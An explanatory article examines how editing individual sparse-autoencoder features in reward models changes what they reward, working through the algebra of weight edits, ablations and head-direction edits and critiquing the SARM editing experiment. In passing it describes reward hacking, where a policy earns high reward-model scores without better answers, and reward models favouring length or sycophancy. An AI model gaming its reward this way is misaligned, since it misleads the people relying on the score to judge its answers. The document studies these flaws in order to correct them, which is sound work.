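# Editing individual sparse features in reward models: how much control it gives over what is rewarded

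## Reward models, sparse features and the three kinds of edit

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good the answer is. Developers of large language models use that number in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score highly. In best-of-N selection, they have the policy write N answers and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods favor whatever the reward model scores highly, so if it scores long answers too highly, people get long-winded answers.

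Most reward models don't show why one answer scored higher than another, and changing what they reward usually means retraining them. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers tried a more targeted method. They rewrote the model's internal state as a short list of active "features", each with a label such as "ethical considerations", and then changed how much a single feature counted towards the score. If the score is a weighted sum of such features, changing one weight might change one preference without affecting the others.

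### Training on pairs of answers

The training data are comparisons: a prompt, two answers, and a mark from a person or an AI judge for the better one. To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every item has a hidden strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

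$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The reward model supplies $r$. Training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over the pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 it falls to 0.13, and if the chosen answer trails by 2 it rises to 2.13.

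The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. This difference is called the margin, and its sign shows which answer the model prefers. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and so does adding a different constant for each prompt, because the two answers in a pair share a prompt. A score of 4.5 therefore means little by itself. Similarly, an edit to a reward model can change scores a great deal without changing any preference, if it moves the scores of both answers in each pair equally.

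Margins can also be tiny. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that one reward model gave to three accounts of Schrödinger's cat. A correct sentence got 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" swapped for "entanglement", which makes it false, got 4.47, and a longer version of the false sentence got 4.66. When margins are this small, a modest edit can flip a ranking, whether or not the editor meant to change that ranking.

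The score itself usually comes from a very simple last step. Developers take a language model and fit it with a linear layer, the reward head. The network reads the prompt and answer, and the head turns the hidden state $h$ (the list of numbers that the network holds at the last token of the text) into the score:

$$r = w^{\top}h + b.$$

In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the models that *reward-lens* (2026) examines, $h$ has 4,096 coordinates, so the head has 4,096 weights. The constant $b$ cancels in any margin, so the margin is $w^{\top}(h_c - h_r)$.

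Those coordinates mostly don't stand for single qualities such as politeness or accuracy, so one usually can't adjust how a quality is rewarded by editing one matching weight. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that researchers look for meaning in combinations of neurons because individual neurons in these networks tend to activate in unrelated contexts.

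### Why adjust a reward model, and the older way of doing it

One reason to adjust a reward model is that it may reward the wrong things. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user) among the attributes that reward models can favour over correctness. The other reason is that people disagree about what should be rewarded. Standard RLHF pools all annotators' judgements into one reward function, which assumes that they share an objective. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) rejects this assumption for many real settings.

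The easiest adjustment is to describe the user in the prompt. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, tested this on 165,888 synthetic answer pairs that varied in values (drawn from the World Values Survey) and in style. Without a profile, the reward models they tested favoured secular values and verbose, confident language. With a full profile of some 200 value statements plus the user's style preferences, the best model picked the right answer about 75% of the time, against more than 99% when the prompt held only the relevant preferences. The second figure somewhat exaggerates the gap, because they kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly under that easier condition. Even so, prompting seems to give uneven control. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that it is also coarse, since no natural instruction expresses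 a weight of 0.7 on one value and 0.3 on another.

An older method does provide numerical weights. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that first predicts ratings on 19 named attributes, such as helpfulness, honesty and code readability, and then combines them. A small gating network sets the 19 weights for each prompt, so that safety can count for more when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer. As with today's feature edits, the aim was to let people see what a model rewards and correct it. If a score turned out to be 40% helpfulness and 60% length, for example, the model's owner could shift all the weight to helpfulness.

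Although the attributes had separate names, most of their scores were strongly correlated with verbosity, so a weight on one of them was partly a weight on length. Wang and colleagues subtracted just enough of the verbosity score from each attribute's score to bring the correlation to zero on a reference dataset.

The remaining difficulty was labelling. ArmoRM drew on eight datasets with a total of roughly 585,000 rated examples. Two hundred annotators in the United States rated the 35,000 examples in one dataset, and GPT-4 rated the 240,000 in another. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, object to the expense of such ratings and add that how the model computes each attribute score remains opaque. Expense is less of a problem when an AI does the rating, but an attribute that nobody thought to rate beforehand still has no weight to adjust.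 Sparse features could avoid this limit because they are labelled after training.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, fairly small network that learns to copy a hidden state through a narrow passage. Nobody tells it which concepts to look for. The version that the work on reward models mostly uses is the TopK autoencoder, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted to language models at OpenAI. It computes

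$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 .$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset from the hidden state $h$ and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per feature, which gives each feature a raw activation. There are many more features than coordinates in $h$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each feature also has a decoder vector $d_i$, which is a direction in the hidden state. The decoder rebuilds the state by multiplying each $d_i$ by its feature's activation $z_i$ and adding the results. Training reduces the squared distance between the original state and the rebuilt one. Because only $k$ features can be used for any one state, this error is lowest when the features are directions that recur across many texts.

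Earlier autoencoders penalized the sum of the activations instead of using a TopK step. According to Gao and colleagues, that penalty pushes every positive activation towards zero and controls the number of active features only indirectly, whereas TopK fixes the number directly. *Llama Scope* (2024), a public collection of TopK autoencoders for the model Llama-3.1-8B, also rescales each decoder vector to length one during training. Otherwise the network could produce small activations and make up for them with long decoder vectors.

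A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a model's internal states perfectly. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, and when they replaced GPT-4's states with the reconstructions, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Some features also stop activating during training. Without countermeasures, this can happen to up to 90% of them. The 16-million-feature autoencoder was trained with countermeasures and lost 7%.

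At this stage a feature has only an index number and a direction, and its label comes from the texts that activate it. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through language models, recorded where each feature activated, and showed 40 short activating excerpts per feature to another language model, which wrote a description. To test each description, they gave it to a scoring model, which had to tell activating texts from non-activating ones. They estimated that labelling a million features costs $200.

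A feature's label depends on which excerpts it is based on. Descriptions written from only the strongest activations tend to fit those precisely but leave out the rest of the feature's range, while descriptions written from the whole range can be too vague to mean much. Gao and colleagues warn that labels can be too broad. One feature activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description covering every use of "stop" still scored highly under an earlier grading method. These descriptions cover the texts on which a feature activates, not the effects of changing it. Paulo and colleagues score those effects separately, by intervening on the feature and examining the text the model then writes.

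### Three places to intervene

A *weight edit* needs a reward model whose head reads the features themselves. Zhang and colleagues built one, SARM, which feeds the sparse code $z$ straight into the head:

$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i .$$

The editor picks a feature by its label and changes its coefficient $w_i$. The activations $z_i$ stay the same because nothing upstream of the head has changed. If feature $i$ is inactive on an answer, that answer's score stays the same too.

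*Feature ablation* works on ordinary reward models and intervenes much earlier in the network. As the model reads an answer, *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes the hidden state at an intermediate layer for each token except special tokens, encodes it into features, sets the chosen ones to zero, and replaces the original state with the decoded result. The later layers process this changed state, and the unmodified reward head computes the score. Because many nonlinear layers lie between the edit and the score, the size of a feature's activation does not determine how much the score changes. The replacement also loses whatever the autoencoder does not reconstruct, so it would change the score somewhat even if no features were set to zero.

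A *head-direction edit* leaves the hidden state alone and changes the ordinary head $w$. Liu, Miao and colleagues choose a direction $C$ in the hidden state that stands for an attribute and subtract part of the head's component along it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C}{C^{\top}C + \epsilon}\,C .$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the component entirely, and $\lambda = 0.5$ removes half of it. For a head with weights $(3, 4)$ and a direction $(1, 0)$, full removal gives $(0, 4)$ and half removal gives $(1.5, 4)$. The direction can be a feature's decoder vector. In BiasReducer, it is instead the covariance between the hidden state and the activation of a sparse coordinate that the researchers had trained to track a property such as length. The edit applies even when the feature is inactive. It changes the score of any answer whose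 hidden state has a component along $C$, which in practice will be nearly every answer.

### What would count as control

If an edit is meant to stop a reward model favouring long answers, it can be tested on pairs where a longer, worse answer used to win. The better answer should now score higher. A change in average scores is not enough to show this, because in the Bradley-Terry formula the preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores.

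The next check is whether other rankings remain unchanged. An off-target effect is any change that the edit was not meant to cause. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* describes an extreme case in language models that researchers steer towards several values at once. Steering towards one value also affects the others, and if every request merely makes the answers more opinionated, the weights that the user asked for are meaningless.

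Researchers usually check a reward model for damage by measuring pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. This can miss many changes. If an edit makes 50 correct rankings out of 1,000 wrong and corrects 50 wrong ones, accuracy stays the same even though 100 rankings have changed. Counting the flipped pairs would be a more direct test.

An edit that passes both checks on the data used to design it may still fail on new prompts or on a reward model built from a different base model. It may also fail once a policy trains on the edited score, because training pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers, which can include ones that no test set contains (over-optimisation). Good benchmark results are only limited evidence that training will go well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that even a reward model ranked near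 the top of its benchmark can produce a markedly worse policy when the two are built on different base models.

RewardBench 2, one of two benchmarks that recur in work on these edits, has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. In the first five domains, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the model succeeds if it scores the right one highest, so random guessing would score about 25%. The ties domain asks questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every correct answer should outscore every incorrect one, by a margin larger than the score differences among the correct answers. The final score is an unweighted average over the domains. Because the domains differ in size, a changed result on one of the 160 instruction-following prompts moves the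 final score about three times as far as a changed result on one of the 495 focus prompts.

RM-Bench tests edits aimed at style more directly. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, maths and code, each with a right and a wrong answer. Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o write both answers in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the Easy split the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the Normal split the styles match, and in the Hard split the wrong answer is more elaborate. Leading reward models of 2024 scored only 46.6% on Hard comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance. Two years later, the five unedited reward models that Liu, Miao and colleagues tested scored between 44.6% and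 60.0%.

A higher Hard score after an edit is welcome but ambiguous, because the reward model may have come to ignore style or may have switched from preferring elaborate answers to preferring plain ones. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three splits, while one that had switched would lose on Easy what it gained on Hard. Interpreting the Hard score therefore requires the other two.

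## What the algebra guarantees and what it leaves open

When the reward head reads sparse features directly, the score of an answer is

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i .$$

Suppose an editor multiplies one weight $w_i$ by a constant $c$. The activations stay the same, so only the term $w_i z_i$ changes, to $c\,w_i z_i$, and the score moves by

$$r' - r = (c-1)\,w_i z_i .$$

This holds exactly, for any text and any $c$. Setting $c = 2$ doubles the feature's contribution, $c = 0$ deletes it, and a negative $c$ turns a reward into a penalty. On a text where the feature is inactive, $z_i = 0$ and the score does not change. If the editor changes two weights, the score changes by the sum of the two separate changes.

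How many scores an edit leaves unchanged depends on how often the feature is active. In SARM, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built this way, the number of features is 16 times the dimension of the hidden state, and the number of activations the TopK step keeps is 3/64 of that dimension. At most 3 features in 1,024, or about 0.3%, can therefore be active on any one text. An edit would leave about 99.7% of scores unchanged if all features were equally common, but some almost never activate, so others must activate more often than average. Editing a feature for something like "general advice" presumably changes a large share of scores.

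### No need for orthogonal features

Zhang and colleagues credit SARM's selective control to features that each have a single meaning and are approximately orthogonal (at right angles to one another). The formula above depends on neither property, and it would hold even if the encoder's weights were random and every label were wrong. Orthogonality usually concerns the decoder vectors, which SARM doesn't use to compute a score because its head takes the encoder's output as input.

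Editing a feature changes the scores of exactly those texts on which the feature is active. Clear, separate meanings matter because an editor with a good label for the feature has reason to expect that these are the texts they had in mind.

Overlap between directions does matter in a head-direction edit. Take the decoder vector $d_1$ of feature 1, scaled to length one. Removing the head's whole component along it changes the score by

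$$-(w^{\top}d_1)(d_1^{\top}h),$$

and $d_1^{\top}h$ picks up something from every active feature whose decoder vector isn't at right angles to $d_1$. Suppose $d_1^{\top}d_2 = 0.3$ and $w^{\top}d_1 = 0.5$, and consider a text on which only feature 2 is active, at 2.0. Leaving aside the autoencoder's offset and its reconstruction error, the hidden state has a component of 0.6 along $d_1$. The edit therefore lowers the score by 0.30 although feature 1 is inactive.

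*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) removes several directions from a reward head at once. Each direction represents one kind of reward hacking, in which an answer earns a high score without being better. Because these directions can overlap, *HARVE* first computes a set of orthogonal directions that span the same space, so that the edit does not subtract any shared part twice. This step does not address overlap between the removed directions and qualities that the reward model should reward.

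### From scores to preferences

For two answers $A$ and $B$ with the margin $m = r(A) - r(B)$, applying the score formula to both and subtracting gives

$$m' = m + (c-1)\,w_i\,[z_i(A) - z_i(B)] .$$

Editing a feature's weight can change which of two answers is preferred only if the feature's activation differs between them. If a feature with a weight of 0.10 has an activation of 3.0 in both answers, multiplying the weight by 101 adds 30 points to each score and leaves the preference unchanged. This is probably common for features that track the topic of the prompt, since both answers are about the same thing. An edit can also change the ranking of an answer on which the feature is inactive, because the other answer's score changes.

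BiasReducer, the method of Liu, Miao and colleagues, ranks candidate edits partly by the average absolute change they cause in reward scores. An edit that raised every score equally would do well on that measure without changing how the model ranks responses.

Setting $m'$ to zero gives the multiplier at which a pair becomes tied:

$$c^{*} = 1 - \frac{m}{w_i\,[z_i(A)-z_i(B)]} .$$

The ranking reverses once $c$ passes $c^{*}$. For example, deleting the feature ($c = 0$) reverses a ranking only if the feature contributed more than the winner's lead. Each pair has its own $c^{*}$, but the editor has to choose one $c$ for all pairs.

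### One multiplier, two pairs

An editor might raise the weight of a feature labelled "safety warnings" from its current 0.10, hoping that safe answers will score higher than harmful ones.

In pair one, the safe answer scores 0.20 lower than the harmful one. The feature's activation is 2.0 in the safe answer and 0.5 in the harmful one, so each unit added to $c$ shifts the margin by $0.10 \times 1.5 = 0.15$ towards the safe answer. The safe answer ranks higher once $c$ exceeds 2.33.

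In pair two, the safe answer already leads by 0.05. Its activation is again 2.0, but the harmful answer, which is full of quoted warnings, has an activation of 3.0. Each unit added to $c$ now moves the margin by 0.10 in favour of the harmful answer, which wins once $c$ exceeds 1.5.

| Multiplier $c$ | Pair one: safe minus harmful | Pair two: safe minus harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no edit) | −0.20 | +0.05 |
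| 1.5 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 2.0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2.5 | +0.025 | −0.10 |

At $c = 2.5$ the edit corrects the ranking of the first pair but reverses the correct ranking of the second, so pairwise accuracy is still 50%. At $c = 2$ both rankings are wrong. No multiplier gets both right, because the first pair is ranked correctly only when $c$ is above 2.33 and the second only when $c$ is below 1.5. The scores of both safe answers rise steadily with $c$, by 0.30 at $c = 2.5$, so someone who looked only at those scores would think the edit had worked.

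The numbers are invented (the SARM weights that Zhang and colleagues print are all below 0.001 in absolute value), but the situation in pair two is realistic. SARM's feature 34669 is labelled "Risk-taking and consequences", and one of the texts that activate it tells a would-be identity thief to be "careful not to get caught" and lists the penalties. SARM gives this feature a negative weight, which seems sensible given such texts. An editor who read only the label might think the feature detects responsible caution and raise the weight.

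### Several features for one concept

The formula describes the effect of editing one feature, but a concept may be spread over several features. In SARM, feature 17289 has the label "Harmful actions and advice", feature 30565 concerns instructions for illegal acts, and feature 11941 concerns violence and crime. All three have negative weights, and a guide to building a bomb could plausibly activate one or more of them.

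Suppose three such features each have a weight of −0.10, and a harmful answer activates them at 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. Their combined penalty is 0.45. A safe answer activates none of them, but the harmful answer still scores 0.30 higher because of other features. Doubling all three weights would subtract another 0.45 from the harmful answer's score and put the safe answer ahead by 0.15. Doubling only the first would subtract 0.20, leaving the harmful answer ahead by 0.10. If another harmful answer activates only the second and third features, editing the first has no effect on its score.

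A larger multiplier would only partly fix the problem. Multiplying the first weight by 3.25 would take the full 0.45 off the first harmful answer's reward, but it would still miss the second answer. It would also increase the penalty on any harmless text that activates the first feature.

Redundancy also makes individual weights hard to interpret. If two features always have the same activation $z$, they contribute $(w_1 + w_2)z$ to the score, so the training loss depends only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 0.10 and 0.10 produce the same scores as weights of 0.50 and −0.30. Yet doubling $w_1$ adds $0.10z$ to the score in the first case and $0.50z$ in the second, where the negative weight had been offsetting much of $w_1$. Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but the more strongly two are correlated, the less the training data determine how the weight is split between them.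 A small weight therefore doesn't prove that the concept has little effect on the score, and two models with nearly identical scores can respond quite differently to the same edit.

Editing the whole group of features avoids much of this, and the result is easy to calculate because the changes add up exactly. The editor still has to find the whole group, which is harder when a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one on some cases that the broader feature's label seems to cover.

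### Switching a feature off inside the network

In feature ablation, the effect on the score also depends on the layers after the edit. Write $f$ for those layers together with the reward head, and $\hat h$ for the autoencoder's reconstruction of the state $h$. In the simplest case, with one altered token, the change in score has two parts:

$$f(\hat h - z_i d_i) - f(h) = \underbrace{\big[f(\hat h) - f(h)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\big[f(\hat h - z_i d_i) - f(\hat h)\big]}_{\text{feature}} .$$

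If $f$ were linear, the feature part would be $-z_i$ times a constant, as in a weight edit with $c = 0$. But the later layers are nonlinear, so the effect of removing a feature depends on what else is in the state. For example, a later unit might output $\max(0, a + b - 3)$, where the feature supplies $a = 2$ and other content supplies $b$. Removing the feature lowers the output by 0 when $b = 0$, by 1 when $b = 2$ and by 2 when $b = 5$, although the feature's activation is the same in all three cases.

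Sun and colleagues measured how much reconstruction alone changes the score of one Llama-based reward model by inserting reconstructions without zeroing any feature. In layers 0 to 9, which they later edited, the score shifted by 0.65 to 1.14 depending on the layer, and in later layers the shift became erratic. These shifts are for single texts, so they may partly cancel when two answers are compared.

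The errors may not cancel completely. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original state can predict about half of the autoencoder's error vector. The errors are therefore partly systematic. For example, answers that contain code could receive consistently different errors from answers that don't.

An editor could avoid the reconstruction part by subtracting $z_i d_i$ from the original state instead of replacing the state. Texts on which the feature is inactive at every token would then keep exactly the same scores. Sun and colleagues chose replacement because it keeps the edited state within the range that the autoencoder can represent. Their choice makes some sense, because the later layers might behave oddly when given a state unlike any in training, but it gives up the guarantee that those texts keep their scores.

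An autoencoder can also score well on reconstruction and still lose information the model needs. The 16-million-feature autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2% on a common measure of fidelity, even though its reconstructions made GPT-4's predictions worse. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) explain how another measure, the share of variance explained, can mislead. In many language models a few coordinates take enormous values, so nearly all the variation between hidden states lies along one direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reproduces the rest badly. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

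### When ablation breaks a cancellation

Delisle and Tan also found that the dominant direction has no unique breakdown into features. For example, suppose the signal is the two-dimensional vector $(10, 0)$. One feature pointing along $(1, 0)$ with an activation of 10 rebuilds it perfectly. So do two features pointing along $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, each with an activation of 6.25, because their vertical parts cancel. Zeroing the first of these two leaves $(5, -3.75)$, which halves the horizontal component and adds a vertical component that the original signal did not have.

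Something like this seems to happen in practice. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of a feature's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature, averaged over the 50 most important features in each of four models. In five models, 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage also had no counterpart in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 for randomly chosen features. So a feature can look important under ablation largely because of how one training run happened to divide up a signal.

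TopK permits this because it limits how many features are active, not how strongly they activate. In the example above, the pair of features needs a total activation of 12.5 where the single feature needs 10, but TopK scores both solutions equally. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on total activation for GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

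Delisle and Tan studied ordinary language models, so it is unclear how far this affects reward models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the huge values occur mainly at the first position of the text, and excluding that position cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. Sun and colleagues work with reward models from that family and do not edit special tokens, including the one that opens a text, so their ablations may largely avoid this problem.

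### Later layers that compensate

Self-repair further complicates ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled an attention layer in a language model and found that another layer compensated for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to single attention heads across a wide range of text. The compensation was imperfect and noisy, but because of it, the size of an ablation's effect could understate the component's contribution.

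More recent work suggests that the process is more orderly than it looked, and that no component switches on to repair the damage from an ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four language models judge statements true or false. In each model they identified one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the verdict, weakened the true-or-false signal in those neurons by different amounts, and measured how later components responded. Of 81 later components, 68 changed their contribution reliably and in near proportion to the amount of signal removed. Fifty-two of them had been counteracting the signal all along, and they counteracted it less as it weakened.

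Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Someone who had measured these couplings could perhaps forecast an ablation's effect fairly well. But the proportionality held only within the normal range of activations, and setting a component to zero removes a different amount of signal in each prompt. In models with two such neurons, weakening both slightly also moved the later components by more than the sum of the separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues edited neurons in language models, and sparse features in reward models may behave differently. A weight edit avoids the issue because no layer comes after the head.

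### What the editor still has to measure

Because the effect of a weight edit can be calculated exactly, an editor can run the reward model once over a set of answer pairs, record each margin and each activation, and then calculate which rankings would flip at any value of $c$ for any feature. With ablation, the editor has to run the later layers again for each new choice of features.

Such a calculation covers only the recorded pairs. The algebra can't show whether the edit will work as intended on other texts. That depends partly on how many harmful answers leave a "harm" feature at zero, because editing the feature can't change those answers' scores. It also depends on what else activates the feature, because the scores of those texts will change too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training an autoencoder without supervision does not guarantee that its features will match the concepts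 people want.

The editor also needs to know which answer in each pair has the higher activation, and how large the difference is relative to the margin. An accurate label doesn't provide this information. In pair two above, even a feature that detected warnings perfectly would activate more on the harmful answer, because that answer contains more warnings.

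## A reward model built from sparse features: the demonstration and its limits

Zhang and colleagues posted their article on SARM in August 2025 and published it in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. They conclude that editing a feature's weight allows "precise manipulation of reward model preferences". Their evidence is one experiment in which they changed the weight of one safety feature, and the scores of safe answers rose while most other scores barely moved. They did not report whether any ranking changed.

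### How SARM is built

Zhang and colleagues train SARM in two stages. They first train a TopK autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama-3 language model run on about a billion tokens of web text. They use only the hidden state at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, whereas many autoencoders are trained on every token. They chose this because they wanted features that capture what a sentence is about and not just its individual words.

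The autoencoder for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 65,536 features, 16 for each coordinate of the hidden state, and at most 192 can be active at once. Zhang and colleagues list the same figures on the download page for a released version of the model.

In the second stage they cut the language model off at the middle layer, attach the autoencoder's encoder there, and add a head with one weight per feature. They freeze the encoder and train the lower layers and the head on 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Because they discard 16 of the 32 layers, the finished model has about 4.3 billion parameters. Each stage took about 40 GPU-hours to train, the second on faster GPUs.

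### The features and their weights

Once SARM was trained, Zhang and colleagues ran it on RM-Bench answers, collected the texts that activated each feature, and asked GPT-4o to describe what those texts had in common. They print ten features with their labels and weights:

| Feature | Label | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| 5500 | General advice | +7.63 |
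| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| 36785 | Guidance and support | +3.60 |
| 57250 | Numerical calculations and problem-solving | +3.51 |
| 30565 | Instruction for committing illegal action | −5.46 |
| 11941 | Violence and crime | −5.76 |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |
| 34669 | Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 |

The weights have the signs one would hope for. For example, the model learned a negative weight for advice on credit card theft from preference pairs alone, without being told that such advice is bad. But Zhang and colleagues chose these ten examples from 65,536 features. They don't report how many of those features received a clear label, although GPT-4o graded each one from 1 to 5 for how consistent its texts were. A diagram in the conference version shows three more features, for compliments, profanity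 and getting round restrictions, with weights much smaller than any in the table.

The sizes of the weights are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report no activations alongside them, so a reader can't tell how many points any feature adds to or takes from the reward.

The sizes of the weights may also depend on how long training lasted. Three passes over 80,000 pairs in batches of 512 make about 470 updates, and the learning rate was 0.000004. If Zhang and colleagues used the Adam optimiser here, as they did for the autoencoder, each update would typically move a weight by no more than about the learning rate. A weight that started at zero could then reach roughly 0.002, or about half that if the learning rate declined during training, as it often does. The version they released for others to train has a head full of zeros, which suggests that their own training started there too.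 The largest weight in the table is 0.0009, so this rough calculation suggests that some weights were still growing when training stopped. If so, two features with similar weights could differ a lot in how much they matter.

SARM computes an answer's score from its final token alone, so a feature affects the score only if it is active there. Several of the texts printed under the labels look like sentences from earlier in an answer, such as "To commit fraud, there are several steps you need to take." If GPT-4o based its labels on such sentences, the labels describe what activates a feature at the end of a sentence, which may differ from what activates it at the end of a long answer. Other texts look like closing lines. One of the three under "Ethical considerations" is a polite offer to answer further questions, so raising that feature's weight might partly reward polite endings.

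### The editing test

To find a feature to edit, Zhang and colleagues used the safety portion of RM-Bench, where each prompt has a better and a worse answer. They scored each feature by how much more it activates on the better answers, using a method from *SAFER* (2025), and chose the highest-scoring one. They then multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored the answers in RewardBench 2.

They then split those answers into a target set and a complement set. The target set contained the chosen (correct) answers to safety prompts. The complement set contained the rejected answers to safety prompts and all answers to non-safety prompts. After the edit, the distribution of scores shifted clearly upward in the target set and stayed largely unchanged in the complement set.

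Two things support this result. Zhang and colleagues selected the feature on one benchmark and tested it on another, so the feature evidently responds to something the two share. The complement set was also broad, covering maths, factual questions and instruction following. If the feature had been active on most answers of every kind, a large enough edit would have moved both distributions.

Much of this result, however, follows from the score formula. Raising a feature's positive weight must raise the score of every answer on which the feature is active, and no others, so any feature is "causally controllable", as Zhang and colleagues call it, in this narrow sense. The experiment's main finding is therefore that the chosen feature is active on many good safety answers and inactive or only weakly active on most others. Zhang and colleagues could have shown this more directly by reporting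 the share of answers in each group on which the feature is active.

The write-up also omits most of what a reader needs to judge the strength of the effect. Neither the main text nor the appendix states the feature's number, its label, the constant or the average size of the shift. The introduction describes a case study of "a subset of safety-related features", but the method section describes editing only one, and the figure captions also refer to one. Without the constant, the reader can't tell whether the effect took a doubling of the weight or a hundredfold increase, which could make one feature outweigh the other 191 that may be active on the same answer.

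Zhang and colleagues chose the feature using answer pairs that other researchers had already sorted into safe and unsafe, rather than by reading feature labels. An editor who wanted to reward brevity or humour would need a similar set of pairs, or would have to trust the labels. SARM can be trained without attribute ratings, but finding the right feature this way brings back some of the need for them.

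### What a shift in scores can hide

Preferences depend only on margins, so the target set should be compared with the rejected safety answers. Zhang and colleagues put those answers in the complement set, with a much larger number of answers to unrelated prompts.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, of which 450 are about safety. Zhang and colleagues describe each item as a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. If they kept one rejected answer per prompt, the complement set has 3,280 answers, of which 450 (about 14%) are rejected safety answers. If they kept all three wrong answers, the share is closer to a fifth. Either way, a large change in the rejected safety answers would change the complement set's overall distribution only slightly.

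For example, suppose an edit adds one point to every answer on which the feature is active, and the feature is active on 60% of chosen safety answers and 2% of answers to other prompts. The table shows the effect of varying the share of rejected safety answers on which the feature is active.

| Rejected safety answers with the feature active | Average shift, target set | Average shift, complement set | Average change in safety margins |
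|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.60 | +0.03 | +0.50 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.60 | +0.13 | −0.20 |

In all three cases the target set moves by 0.60 and the complement set by much less. Shifts of 0.03 and 0.13 would be hard to tell apart in a plot if the scores range over several points. But the edit strengthens the preference for safe answers in the first case, has no effect on it on average in the second, and weakens it in the third.

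The first case is the most plausible because Zhang and colleagues picked the feature for being more active on better answers. But they picked it using RM-Bench, and they don't report whether it is also more active on better answers in RewardBench 2.

Even in the first case, the edit could do some damage that doesn't show in the average. If the feature is active on 2% of the 2,830 answers to other prompts, the edit changes about 57 scores. An extra point could easily decide a close comparison, but 57 changed scores would be almost invisible in the plot.

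There was also little room for improvement on safety. The 8B-based SARM already ranked the right answer first on 91.3% of the 450 safety prompts, so an edit could correct at most about 39 rankings and could break any of the others. Rejecting harmful answers more firmly may still be useful in training, but a domain in which the model often prefers the wrong answer would have been a better test of whether an edit can change preferences.

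Zhang and colleagues could have checked most of this with little extra work. They had already rescored both the chosen and the rejected answers, so they could have subtracted one score from the other and counted how many safety rankings the edit corrected, how many it reversed, and how many rankings changed in the other domains. They could also have repeated the test with features for maths or offensive language, both of which appear among their labelled examples.

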